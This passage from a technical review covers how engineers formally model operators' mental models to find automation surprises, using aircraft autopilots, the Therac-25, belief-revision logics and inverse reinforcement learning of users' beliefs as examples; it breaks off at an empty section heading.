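Bredereke and Lankenau define surprise through *refinement*, the relation between a specification and a program that correctly implements it. They treat the operator's mental model as the specification that the machine has to implement.

The definition uses pairs called failures. A failure (*t*, *X*) means that after the trace *t*, the process may refuse every event in the set *X*. If *M* is what the operator expects and *P* is the machine as the operator perceives it, then *P* refines *M* when

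traces(*P*) ⊆ traces(*M*) and failures(*P*) ⊆ failures(*M*)

The first part means that the machine does nothing the operator thinks impossible, and the second means that it never fails to do something the operator is entitled to expect. Bredereke and Lankenau call any violation an automation surprise, and a mode confusion if it remains after they reduce both models to what matters for safety.

In their telephone example, a caller who has dialled expects either a ringing tone or an engaged tone, without knowing which. Either tone is consistent with the caller's model, but silence is not. Full control would permit silence, because a silent phone produces no unexpected observation. The refinement test is rightly stricter, since a machine that fails to respond can be as dangerous as one that responds wrongly.

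In another respect, Bredereke and Lankenau's test is more lenient than those of most earlier researchers, who required the two models to be equivalent. They argue that refinement in one direction is enough, because people who know that either of two things could happen are not surprised by either one. They suspect that the others asked for equivalence partly because few software tools could check refinement. They admit that keeping track of many open possibilities can overload an operator, and recommend designing machines whose choices are visible. This matters in the 737 case, where a pilot who knew that the aircraft might descend or climb would not be surprised, but still could not choose a safe setting.

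The word "perceives" in the definition is important. Bredereke and Lankenau model the operator's senses separately from the operator's knowledge, so they can distinguish four causes of mode confusion:

- The operator has wrong knowledge of the machine.
- The operator ignores a part of that knowledge that matters for safety.
- The operator misses or misperceives an event.
- The operator makes a slip in applying a correct model.

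Bredereke and Lankenau tried the method on Rolland, a motorised wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself and then returns to its original direction. The mental model was Lankenau's own. Lankenau had seen the software but drove by a simpler set of rules, and could write these down directly in a formal language. The researchers then extracted the machine model from the program code. The detailed models were too large to compare, so the researchers simplified them, for example by reducing a range of speeds to "standstill", "slow" and "fast".

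Writing the models exposed one problem before the computer had checked anything. When the wheelchair turns, its back swings outwards and may come close to an obstacle behind the user. The wheelchair then changes course or brakes for no reason the user can see. Bredereke and Lankenau proposed a light to show when the wheelchair is avoiding an obstacle.

The computer found two more problems that were new to them. One came from the delay before a user feels the wheelchair move, which lets the user give a second command before feeling the effect of the first. The other was Lankenau's mistaken belief that the wheels always straightened when the wheelchair stopped. The user can turn them while the wheelchair is stationary. A user who doesn't know this may start to turn too late to get past a nearby obstacle.

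With the corrected models, the computer searched about 100,000 states and found no further confusion. This proves that the simplified wheelchair will not surprise a user with exactly this mental model. It does not guarantee this for anyone else, or for Lankenau if he forgets a rule.

### Designs that no mental model fits

Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, argues that analysts do not need a separate mental model for every operator, even if each proof applies to only one person's model. Rushby attributes most reported surprises to automation designed so badly that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately", rather than to one operator's peculiar misconception. An analyst can find such designs with a generic mental model, built from the displays, the manual and the expectation that the machine follows fairly simple and regular rules.

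Rushby's evidence comes from checks on the autopilots of the 737, the MD-88 and the A320. The A320 check was joint work, described in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Rushby, Crow and Javaux, 2000). In all three checks, the computer started from a plausible mental model and found the same sequence of events that had surprised real pilots.

The MD-88 surprise occurred in a NASA simulator study with 22 airline crews. One captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and armed the autopilot's altitude capture, which should have levelled the aircraft off there. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot began to level it off, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling off, and because the capture was no longer armed, the aircraft climbed through 5,000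 feet. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," and stopped the climb at about 5,500 feet.

In the mental model that Rushby used for this case, the pilot believes only that the capture is either armed or not, and that once armed it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. The computer took a quarter of a second to find a sequence of three events that leaves the pilot thinking the capture is armed when it is not. The pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot then selects vertical speed.

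The researchers Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already suggested a repair that kept the capture armed until the aircraft levelled off. Rushby checked the repaired design and found a new disagreement. If the pilot engaged altitude hold on the way up, the autopilot now disarmed the capture, but the pilot's model still had it armed. A third problem remained after this was fixed. A pilot who pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off would think the capture was off, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during that phase, and the two models agreed in all seven reachable states.

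Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether the capture was armed could flip at any moment. This produced many errors, but they became harmless if a light showed whether the capture was armed and the pilot checked it before every action. Rushby made all these changes to his model, which may differ from the real MD-88, so they show how the method works more than how to fix the aircraft.

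These checks became the basis of a design procedure:

1. Write a model of the proposed machine, and an initial mental model based on its manual or on the design itself.
2. Check one against the other. If they disagree, change the design and the mental model, and check again.
3. Simplify the mental model in the way that experience would, by dropping rarely needed conditions and merging similar rules.
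4. Check the simplified model against the machine. If it fails, change the design and repeat the process.

The altitude hold switch would pass the first check, because an accurate manual includes the glideslope exception. It would fail the second, because the simplified model leaves that exception out, and the computer would return the two-event trace from the earlier example. The designers could then make the switch work in glideslope mode, or display clearly that it doesn't. If the design passes, the simplified model can serve as the outline of a manual. The third step depended on a program that Rushby had not yet written. The program would need the thresholds that Javaux did not specify.

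The procedure is more convincing than the claim that most surprises come from designs that no plausible model fits. The claim is true of the 737's capture mode, because the pilot cannot see the altitude that determines the result. It is less clearly true of the MD-88, where the letters "ALT" disappeared from a display window when the autopilot disarmed the capture. A pilot could have learned what the blank window meant, even if few would notice it within a tenth of a second. Three surprises that were already well known are also not enough evidence of what causes most of the others.

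### When the error belongs to one person

Individual errors still matter on machines that people can understand. A few of the pilots whom Sarter and Woods questioned about the aborted take-off gave the right answer at once, so it was possible to form an accurate mental model. Lankenau's mistake about the wheels is another example, because the true rule was no harder to learn than the false one. A generic model based on an accurate manual would not have contained that mistake.

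Finding such errors takes a lot of work. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, note that engineers can model machines because they design them, whereas a model of a person has to account for psychological and social factors that are hard to formalise. Bredereke and Lankenau add that mental models keep changing, and that the model people describe in an interview may differ from the one that guides them during a task.

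Bredereke and Lankenau think that even an imperfect description of one person's mental model is worth checking, because other people may share a confusion it reveals. This is a good reason to investigate an error, but it doesn't indicate how common the error is. An analyst could use generic models to remove the worst designs, then interview operators about the rules that are most dangerous to get wrong.

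When operators change machines, the analyst can start without interviewing them. Rushby suggested checking the mental model for one aircraft, such as the A320, against another aircraft, such as the A340, to find what pilots who switch between them need to learn. For pilots moving from the 737-300 to the 737-800, the check would return a trace in which the pilot pulls the thrust levers to idle at 70 knots, lets go, and sees them advance. A manufacturer could run the same check before every software update. It would list what the update changes for operators who understood the old version correctly, but it would miss what would surprise those who had misunderstood it.

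## Representing false beliefs in logic

A composite model gives the operator one definite belief about the machine's state at each moment. Real operators are often unsure, and logics of knowledge and belief represent this as the set of situations an operator considers possible. These logics can also express what an operator would need to know to act safely, or what a captain believes about the first officer's beliefs.

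### Possible worlds

Suppose a pilot aborts a take-off in a 737-300 at 60 knots. The pilot has been watching the runway instead of the instruments and thinks the aircraft has already passed 64 knots. Two situations fit what the pilot has seen, and logicians call each a *possible world*.

| | World 1 (the actual one) | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Below 64 knots | Above 64 knots |
| Autothrottle mode | N1 | Throttle hold |
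| Levers, if the pilot lets go at idle | Advance | Stay |
| Fits what the pilot has seen | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot believes it may be the actual world | No | Yes |

The pilot knows a statement if it is true in every world that fits what he or she has seen, and believes it if it is true in every world that he or she thinks may be the actual one. Ahrenbach (2017), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, writes the two conditions like this:

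*M*, *w* ⊨ K φ if and only if *M*, *v* ⊨ φ for every world *v* such that *w* R_k *v*

*M*, *w* ⊨ B φ if and only if *M*, *v* ⊨ φ for every world *v* such that *w* R_b *v*

*M*, *w* ⊨ φ means the statement φ is true in world *w* of the model *M*. K stands for "the pilot knows that" and B for "the pilot believes that". The relation R_k connects each world to all the worlds the pilot cannot rule out when in that world, and R_b connects it to the worlds that fit the pilot's beliefs there.

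In World 1, R_k leads to both worlds and R_b leads only to World 2. The pilot therefore believes that the levers will stay, but doesn't know whether they will stay or advance.

The knowledge relation R_k must connect every world to itself, because the actual world always fits what the pilot has seen. Whatever the pilot knows is therefore true. The belief relation R_b only has to connect each world to at least one world, which may be a different one, so the pilot's beliefs can be false.

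This pilot is wrong about the current mode. The analyst needs worlds with different rules to describe a pilot who is wrong about the rules. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) represents each alternative as a whole state machine, together with the states it may currently be in. For a pilot who has practised only high-speed aborts, the only alternative would be the state machine drawn with one circle.

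Rakow's example is a self-driving car that wants to turn across the path of an oncoming car. The self-driving car assumes that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow, but its sensor swaps the two colours at a distance. It therefore begins with a false belief about the other car's speed and corrects it after moving closer.

### What the operator has no way to know

Moses and Shamo used the possible-worlds definition of knowledge to analyse the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the treatment data, then went back to change a value and finished so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The screen showed the new values, but the machine used the old ones.

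In the model, the operator has only the information on the screen, which shows whether data entry is complete and whether the machine is ready or treating. Moses and Shamo compared a sequence in which the machine processes the original data and then the change with one in which it processes only the original data. The screen looks the same at the end of both, so the operator cannot tell them apart. The treatment is wrong in only one of them, so the operator cannot know that it is wrong.

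Moses and Shamo call an operator's knowledge sound if everything the operator concludes is true, and adequate if the operator also recognises every unacceptable state. They prove that no mental model of the Therac-25 can be adequate, so better training could not have solved the problem. An operator who suspected an error after every edit would catch the wrong treatments but would also be mistaken about the correct ones.

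Moses and Shamo propose changing the display. After an edit, the machine would block further action and turn the ready indicator red until it had processed the new data. In the model, this makes the operator's knowledge adequate. They knew the fault before they started, so the case is better evidence that the method can check a repair than that it can discover a flaw.

They also warn that designers cannot add a display for every fact. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, offers a way to choose. A combination of observations, knowledge and possible beliefs is relevant if removing any part of it would make the system do worse.

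### Acting safely on an uncertain reading

An operator who cannot know the exact state of a machine may still be able to act safely if the operator's error is bounded. *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) gives the example of a pilot with an imprecise altimeter. Its logic has one variable for the real altitude, *alt*, and another for the altitude the pilot perceives, *alt*ₐ. Flying changes *alt*, while a separate learning operation changes *alt*ₐ, so the two values can diverge.

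The pilot repeatedly chooses whether to climb or descend at 1,000 feet per second, an unrealistic speed that keeps the arithmetic simple. At most *T* seconds pass between choices, and the altimeter reads too high by less than ε. With altitudes in thousands of feet, the pilot may descend only if he or she believes that

*alt*ₐ − *T* − ε > 0

If *T* is one second and ε is 100 feet, the pilot needs a reading above 1,100 feet. At a reading of 1,150 feet, the real altitude is more than 1,050 feet, so the aircraft is still more than 50 feet up after descending for one second. A pilot who only checked that the reading was above 1,000 feet could begin at a real altitude of 950 feet and hit the ground.

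Martins and colleagues prove that a pilot who follows the rule stays above the ground however many choices he or she makes. The proof assumes that the pilot is right about ε. If a fault made the altimeter read 300 feet too high, the pilot could follow the rule exactly and still crash.

### Working back from an unsafe action

Ahrenbach starts from what a pilot did and infers what the pilot must have believed. The method, called Dynamic Agent Safety Logic, lists the conditions under which each action is safe. It assumes that pilots act only when they believe these conditions hold. If *S* stands for the safety conditions of an action, the argument runs as follows:

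1. *S* is false, but the pilot acts anyway.
2. The pilot must believe *S*, because pilots do only what they believe is safe.
3. The pilot does not know *S*, because nobody can know something false.
4. The pilot believes that he or she knows *S*. The logic assumes this of everyone who believes something.
5. The pilot therefore does not know that he or she does not know *S*, because beliefs cannot contradict each other and knowledge implies belief.

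The conclusion in symbols is ¬K¬K*S*. The pilot who told Sarter and Woods about a previously unnoticed gap in knowledge had been in much the same position.

Ahrenbach applied the argument to Air France flight 447, which was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009 when ice probably blocked one of the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed indicators disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from Normal Law mode to Alternate Law 2, which lacks some of the protections against stalling. The pilot then pulled the nose up hard. In the model, this is safe only if the controls are in Normal Law and all the indicators show cruising speed. Ahrenbach used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to derive that the pilot was unaware of not knowing whether these conditions held.

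The derivation works for any unsafe action, so fitting it to an accident does not test the assumptions. The most doubtful of these is that the pilot and the analyst agree about what is safe. The pilot might have known the mode but not that it removed the stall protection. Or the pilot might have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, which is a reason to raise the nose in any mode. Mamessier and Feigh say the crew did think this at times. The assumption also leaves out slips and desperate gambles.

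Ahrenbach's analysis of Copa Airlines flight 201, which crashed in Panama in 1992, has a similar limitation. Faulty wiring made the captain's attitude indicator show a bank to the left, and the captain rolled the aircraft steeply to the right. In the logic, it follows that the captain was unaware of the correct reading on the backup indicator. But according to investigators, the captain had probably tried to use the backup. Because of outdated training, the captain moved a switch that instead sent the faulty readings to the co-pilot's display. The captain was therefore also wrong about a rule, the one for what the switch did, and the formal analysis leaves this error out.

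Ahrenbach wants to build a monitor that would detect an unsafe input during a flight, infer which readings the pilot had missed, and dim the less important displays. This could help a pilot who had overlooked a reading, but one who had seen it and misunderstood the rule would need an explanation.

### What one partner believes about the other

Before explaining a rule to a person, a machine has to represent that person's mistake separately from its own beliefs. Zhang and Williams (2023), in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs*, give the example of a robot and a person preparing a drink. The robot fetches a mug or a glass, and the person gets coffee or orange juice. The robot knows that coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person thinks that any combination will do.

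Zhang and Williams use a *plausibility model*, in which each agent ranks the possible worlds from most to least plausible. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds at the top of the ranking. The ranking also determines what the agent would believe after learning something new, ψ:

*M*, *w* ⊨ B^ψ φ if and only if min([ψ] ∩ C(*w*)) ⊆ [φ]

C(*w*) is the set of worlds that the agent finds at all plausible in *w*, [ψ] and [φ] are the sets of worlds where each statement is true, and "min" selects the most plausible worlds. The agent believes φ given ψ if φ is true in all of the most plausible worlds where ψ is true. The pilot in the earlier example might rank World 2 first and World 1 second. After seeing the levers advance, the pilot would drop World 2 and believe that the autothrottle is in N1.

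In the drink example, each world contains a list of the task's rules. The person ranks the world without the mug-and-glass rule first, and the robot represents this ranking alongside its own beliefs. The robot can explain the rule, which removes the world without it and leaves the person with the correct world. If the person does not trust the robot, a modeler can set up the ranking so that the explanation fails.

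The robot can also let the person choose a drink and then fetch the right container, so the false belief does no harm. It can instead announce that the drink will be coffee or ask what the person intends. The robot's program, EPike, simulates the next few actions and subtracts a little from a plan's value each time the robot has to speak. It gives no value to an action that would contradict the person's beliefs, so the robot explains such an action before taking it, which should help prevent automation surprises.

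Zhang and Williams compared EPike with a version that assumed both partners had the same beliefs. They ran pairs of software agents on tasks that included word puzzles and search and rescue. In randomly generated tasks, the agents disagreed about up to three rules. Given enough computing time, EPike succeeded more often than the other version, and it failed less often at every time limit. When EPike did not succeed, it had usually run out of time to find a good action.

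No people took part, and the program received a description of both agents' possible beliefs before each task. The experiment therefore shows how a robot can use a correct description of its partner's beliefs, but not how it could get one from a person.

### Revising a mistake and following a change

Removing the world without the rule was the right correction because the person's belief had been false from the start. An operator whose belief was true until the machine changed has to reason differently. Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguished the two cases in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). *Belief revision* corrects beliefs about a situation that has stayed the same, and *belief update* adjusts them to a situation that has changed.

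If the pilot in the aborted take-off now considers both worlds possible, and then learns from the mode display that the autothrottle is not in N1, the pilot should revise. This rules out World 1 and leaves only World 2, so the pilot can also conclude that the aircraft has passed 64 knots.

Suppose instead that the first officer has just made sure that the autothrottle is not in N1, disconnecting it if necessary. The pilot should now update, which means changing each world separately. In World 1, the autothrottle is now off but the speed is still below 64 knots. World 2 stays the same. The pilot has learned nothing about the speed. Revision would lead the pilot to conclude that the aircraft has passed 64 knots, even though disconnecting the autothrottle does not make it faster.

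Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, gives the general formulas:

Revision: [*K* ∗ φ] = min([φ], ≤_K)

Update: [*K* ⋄ φ] = the union of min([φ], ≤_w) over all worlds *w* in [*K*]

The set [*K*] contains the worlds that fit the old beliefs. Revision uses one plausibility ranking, ≤_K, to choose the most plausible worlds where the new information φ is true. Update uses a separate ranking, ≤_w, for each world *w* in [*K*] to find the worlds closest to *w* where φ is true, and keeps all the worlds it finds.

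The update formula does not guarantee a sensible result. Aravanis shows that some rankings satisfy all of Katsuno and Mendelzon's axioms and still produce the same error as revision. In the take-off example, World 2 would rank as the closest alternative to World 1 even though the speed is different. Aravanis therefore adds a requirement that updates leave unrelated facts unchanged.

Even a sensible update is not always the right response to a change. Lang's *Belief Update Revisited* gives the example of an office that contains either Alice or Bob, but not both. If you see Bob leave, you should conclude that Alice was not there. Update cannot produce this conclusion, because it never uses new information to rule out an earlier possibility. Lang argues that update fits only an action that makes something true without giving the agent any information about the earlier situation.

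The same problem arises if the pilot watches the mode display change from N1 to off while the first officer disconnects the autothrottle. The change shows that the aircraft was in World 1.

| How the pilot learns that the autothrottle is not in N1 | What the pilot should conclude about the speed | Result of revision | Result of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads "throttle hold" on the display | Above 64 knots | Above 64 knots | Could be either |
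| Knows that the first officer has made sure of it | Could be either | Above 64 knots | Could be either |
| Sees the display change from N1 to off | Below 64 knots | Above 64 knots | Could be either |

Lang's solution is to attach a time to each belief. "The autothrottle was in N1 a second ago" and "the autothrottle is in N1 now" are then separate statements, and the pilot can revise both. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* likewise calls for methods that can handle changing facts and also revise beliefs about the past.

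Dated beliefs also help when the machine's rules may have changed. Suppose a pilot believes that throttle hold begins at 64 knots but sees the levers advance at 70. If the pilot clearly remembers the levers staying at idle at 70 knots last year, the rule has probably changed. Otherwise, the belief may always have been wrong, and the pilot should doubt it for past flights and similar aircraft too.

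A pilot who doesn't realize that a software update changed a threshold may conclude that they had it wrong all along, and then expect the new threshold on aircraft that still have the old software. If the pilot did have it wrong all along but believes the software changed, they will misinterpret last year's incidents. Users of a chatbot that was updated without notice also have to decide whether it changed or they had misunderstood it, often without a reliable memory of how it used to answer.

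### Operators who miss the consequences

The possible-worlds definitions unrealistically imply that an operator believes everything that follows from his or her beliefs, however long the reasoning. If φ is true in every world the operator considers possible, and "if φ, then ψ" is too, then ψ must be true in all of them, so the operator believes ψ too. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. Moses and Shamo cite the remark that a chess player with this ability would know the result of a game after the first move.

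Pilots do not draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. Three of Sarter and Woods's pilots knew the sequence of autothrottle modes but could not apply it to the aborted take-off. In a logic with omniscience, anyone who knew the modes, their effects and the speed would automatically know what to do.

Some proofs assume perfect reasoning but still apply to real operators. If even a perfect reasoner could not detect the Therac-25's error from the screen, a real operator could not either. Moses and Shamo prove that this holds generally for operators whose conclusions are all true. But a proof that an operator will notice a problem may fail for a person who reasons less well. The altimeter proof, for example, assumes that the pilot always allows correctly for the error and the descent.

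Moses and Shamo therefore propose a more limited kind of knowledge, built in three steps. The operator starts with what the displays show, adds the conclusions a trained person draws automatically, and then applies a fixed list of deductions once. The operator makes no further deductions from the results.

A pilot aborting a take-off might read "60 knots" and "N1" on the displays and automatically recognise that 60 is less than 64. The list of deductions could include "if the speed is below 64 knots and the mode is N1, the levers will advance when released" and "if the levers will advance when released, disconnect the autothrottle first". The pilot can make only the first deduction, because the second depends on its result. This pilot knows both rules but does not know to disconnect the autothrottle, much like the three pilots in the simulator. With enough practice, the pilot might combine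 the two rules into one, which the analyst would then add to the list.

This model can also contain false conclusions, because the deductions on the list need not be correct. Zhang and Williams allow less for human limits. Their robot explains only the rules and leaves the person to work out what follows, but the program still assumes that a person who knows the mug-and-glass rule will see at once that taking the mug rules out juice.

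The more realistic model requires the analyst to decide which deductions a particular operator makes. Moses and Shamo leave open how many deductions a person can make at once, and whether people under less time pressure can chain several together. Two pilots with the same training and displays may differ in both respects, so the analyst has to look at what each one does.

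## Inferring an operator's model from behaviour and predicting how it changes

Operators' actions can reveal beliefs that they could not put into words. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) proposes a way to infer these beliefs from recordings of people steering a machine. Its premise is that an apparent mistake may be sensible given what the operator expected the action to do. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may have braked at the right moment for a dry one. The paper calls such expectations the operator's *internal dynamics model*, an implicit prediction of how each action will affect the system.

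Ahrenbach also used a logic to infer beliefs from actions, but drew a definite conclusion from a single unsafe action. Reddy and colleagues used many actions and allowed for slips.

### From actions to beliefs

The method starts with a rule for how people choose. In state *s*, the operator takes action *a* with probability

π(*a* | *s*) = exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) ÷ Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*′)

*Q*(*s*, *a*), the soft Q-value, measures how well the operator expects the action to turn out, including its later consequences. The sum runs over all available actions. The operator usually takes the action that seems best but sometimes takes a worse one.

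The soft Bellman equation ties these values to the operator's beliefs:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)], with *s*′ drawn from *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

*V*(*s*) = ln Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*T* gives the probability of each next state *s*′, and E is the average over those states. The reward *R* measures how well a step serves the operator's goal, *V* is the value of being in a state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Researchers who infer people's goals usually set *T* to the machine's real behaviour and solve for *R*. Reddy and colleagues instead give people tasks with known goals and solve for *T*.

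The aborted take-off gives a small example, with invented numbers. Suppose that a safe stop is worth 3 points to the pilot and that the effort of disconnecting the autothrottle subtracts 1 point. Below 64 knots, the pilot believes with probability *b* that the levers will stay at idle even if the autothrottle stays connected. Nothing follows this decision, so *V* is zero. Pulling the levers without disconnecting is worth 3*b*, and disconnecting first is worth 3 − 1 = 2.

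A pilot who knows the rule has *b* = 0 and pulls the levers alone with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e²) = 0.12. A pilot who has practised only at high speed has *b* = 1 and does so with probability e³ ÷ (e³ + e²) = 0.73. If an analyst sees a pilot pull the levers alone in seven out of ten low-speed aborts, the fitted value of *b*, which is the value that makes these choices most probable, is about 0.95.

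In a longer task, *Q* depends on everything that might happen later, so no simple formula gives the answer. Reddy and colleagues adjust *Q* and *T* together to make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ −ln π(*a* | *s*) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(*s*, *a*)²

The first sum is small when the model gives high probability to what people did. In the second, δ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, so the sum penalises values of *Q* that do not follow from *T*. The constant ρ sets the weight of this penalty. Each task has its own *Q*, but all tasks share one *T*, because the operator's beliefs about the controls should be the same whatever the goal.

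### Simulated users and a landing game

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set and then try to recover. One user moved around a grid of 49 squares using four buttons but had mixed up what the buttons did. The more target squares the program had data on the user aiming for, the more accurately it recovered the mix-up. A mix-up that was the same on every square was much easier to recover than one that varied from square to square.

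Another user steered a point towards a target with keys that set the point's acceleration, but believed that they set its speed. The point therefore kept moving after the user expected it to stop, and it swung back and forth around the target or left the screen. The program correctly inferred that this user ignored inertia and believed the keys set the speed.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, each giving a task with a known goal. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. The program compared 100 random settings of the game's physics to find those under which the unassisted play made the most sense. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

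The computer used the inferred model to work out where a player expected each key press to take the spacecraft, then fired the thrusters that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

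The game shows that the inferred model is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players held the beliefs described in the model. A player who knows the game's speed but reacts slowly would also play better if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues accept that people may plan with a simplified model even when they know the real rules.

Players also rated their intuitive understanding of the physics higher with help (6.00) than without it (4.58). But the help had changed the machine to suit their expectations, so they may have felt they understood a game they still could not play alone.

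### When a false belief looks like an unusual goal

The pilot who pulls the levers alone seven times out of ten may believe that the levers will stay at idle. But a pilot who knows that they will advance, and hardly cares about stopping, would make the same choices. If a safe stop is worth only 0.15 points to this second pilot, disconnecting first has a value of 0.15 − 1 = −0.85 and pulling the levers alone has a value of zero, so the probability of pulling them alone is again 0.70. Watching more low-speed aborts would not distinguish between the two explanations.

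A different task can distinguish the two pilots. Suppose that in this task both pilots know the brakes work, and the effort of braking subtracts 1 point. The pilot who values a stop at 3 points brakes with probability 0.88, and the one who values it at 0.15 brakes with probability 0.30. The analyst can therefore learn about the pilots' goals from a task where their beliefs agree, then use what they learn to interpret the task where those beliefs may differ.

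Reddy and colleagues rely on the same principle when they use several tasks with known goals. With one task, the program could explain any action by supposing that the operator always expects the best possible result. If an operator pressed "left" while aiming for a target on the right, the program could suppose that the operator expected "left" to lead there. Once the target moves, the same explanation must also fit a new set of actions.

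They also tried limiting the beliefs that the program could infer. It could infer that an operator expected "left" to do what "down" really does, but not that the operator expected a result that no button produces. This helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but not reliably when it varied across the grid.

In another simulation, the program had to infer the goals of a user who mixed up the buttons. It failed when it assumed that the user understood them, and succeeded when it first learned the user's beliefs from tasks with known goals. Learning goals and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than this two-step method.

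Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is very general. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including false beliefs and biases. If *p* is the planner, *R* the goals and π the behaviour, then *p*(*R*) = π. For any behaviour and any goals, some planner connects the two. The same behaviour could come from:

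- a person who wants to do exactly what he or she does at every moment
- a person who would do it whatever the goal
- a person who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action.

The observer has to add an assumption that behaviour cannot supply, such as "this pilot wants to stop the aircraft". Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because these odd explanations are among the simplest, and perfect knowledge of what the person will do does not help either. In an experiment, the researcher can safely assume a goal because the researcher sets it. Assuming a goal is riskier when the person is using a robot at home and may want several things at once.

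The choice rule is also an assumption. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a slightly wrong assumption about how people choose can lead to very large errors in the goals inferred for them. The paper's theorems cover only goals, but an error in inferring either goals or beliefs can cause an error in inferring the other, as the example of the two pilots shows. An analyst should therefore check an inferred belief by using it to predict what the operator will do in a new task.

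### Beliefs that change with each observation

The ten aborted take-offs are unrealistic in one respect. After the first, the pilot would see the levers move forward and would probably not hold the same belief the next time. Reddy and colleagues assume that the internal dynamics model stays the same, which suits an operator who has practised for a while and still finds the machine hard to control. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, treat it as something that changes while the person is at the controls:

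θ(*t* + 1) = *f*(θ(0), *x*(0), …, *x*(*t* + 1), *u*(0), …, *u*(*t*))

Here θ(*t*) is the operator's internal model at time *t*, *x* is the state of the world and *u* is the operator's action. The function *f* describes how the operator learns. It takes the operator's initial model and everything the operator has done and seen since, and gives the next model.

For example, suppose an operator moves a robot arm with hand gestures and expects each gesture to move the arm 1 cm, but it moves only 0.4 cm. If each observation shifts the operator's expectation halfway to the observed distance, the expected distance falls from 1 cm to 0.70 cm after one gesture, 0.55 cm after two and 0.48 cm after three.

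Tian and colleagues do not choose a rule such as "halfway" in advance. They train a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to act as *f*. The training data come from people controlling an unfamiliar robot, and include what the people did but not what they believed. The program adjusts the network and the starting belief to maximise

Σ ln P(*u*(*t*) | *x*(*t*); θ(*t*))

This is the same principle as in the landing game, except that the beliefs that explain the actions may now differ from one moment to the next. The program would therefore have to work out the operator's best actions again at every step, which takes too long. To avoid this, Tian and colleagues assume that the operator thinks of the machine as a linear system and has a quadratic goal:

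*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*)

reward = −*x*ᵀ*Qx* − *u*ᵀ*Ru*

*A* and *B* are tables of numbers that describe how the operator thinks the machine moves. *Q* here penalises distance from the goal, and *R* penalises effort. A known formula then gives the best action for any belief.

The approximation allows complicated learning but only simple beliefs. It can represent an operator who thinks that the arm moves further than it does, or that it drifts to one side, but not one who believes the 64-knot rule, because a linear model has no threshold where the levers begin to behave differently. It also assumes that the operator does not account for what the robot is doing to help.

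### A robot that teaches

Once the robot can predict how a person learns, it can choose actions that help the person learn faster. Tian and colleagues combine the physical state and the operator's internal model into one state, (*x*, θ), and train the robot to maximise the total of

−‖θ − θ\*‖² − ‖*u* − *u*_H‖²

θ\* is the correct model of the machine, *u*_H is the operator's command and *u* is the action that the robot carries out, which is halfway between the operator's command and its own. The robot therefore loses points while the operator's belief is wrong, and also for changing what the operator asked for. It may still pay to interfere early if this corrects the belief sooner.

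In the arm example, the robot could exaggerate the problem by moving only 0.1 cm after the first gesture. The operator's belief would then fall from 1 to 0.55 after one gesture instead of two.

With simulated learners, the robot corrected false beliefs faster than the learners did on their own, and it usually stopped interfering once they were right. The exception was a simulated learner who ignored small errors while controlling a robot arm. The robot kept interfering because the remaining error was too small for this learner to notice.

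Tian and colleagues then tested people with a real robot arm, which they had programmed to pull to one side. Twelve people controlled it without help to provide data on how people learn. Ten others steered the arm around four points on a table, once with the robot teaching them and once without. The direction of the pull changed between the two conditions so people could not reuse what they had learned.

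With teaching, people's commands were closer to optimal (p = 0.001). The robot exaggerated the sideways pull at first, and people's paths then became straighter than those of people without teaching. But participants did not report performing better (p = 0.689) or understanding the robot better (p = 0.299).

The researchers measured the commands while the robot was still contributing half of each movement. Switching the teaching off and having people control the arm alone would be a stronger test of learning. All 22 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers used one model of learning for all of them.

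Beliefs can be confused with other causes of behaviour here too. Tian and colleagues warn that if a person has a bias such as short-sighted planning, the network will adjust the inferred beliefs to compensate. The robot might then try to correct a belief that the person does not have.

### Estimating whether a person will switch

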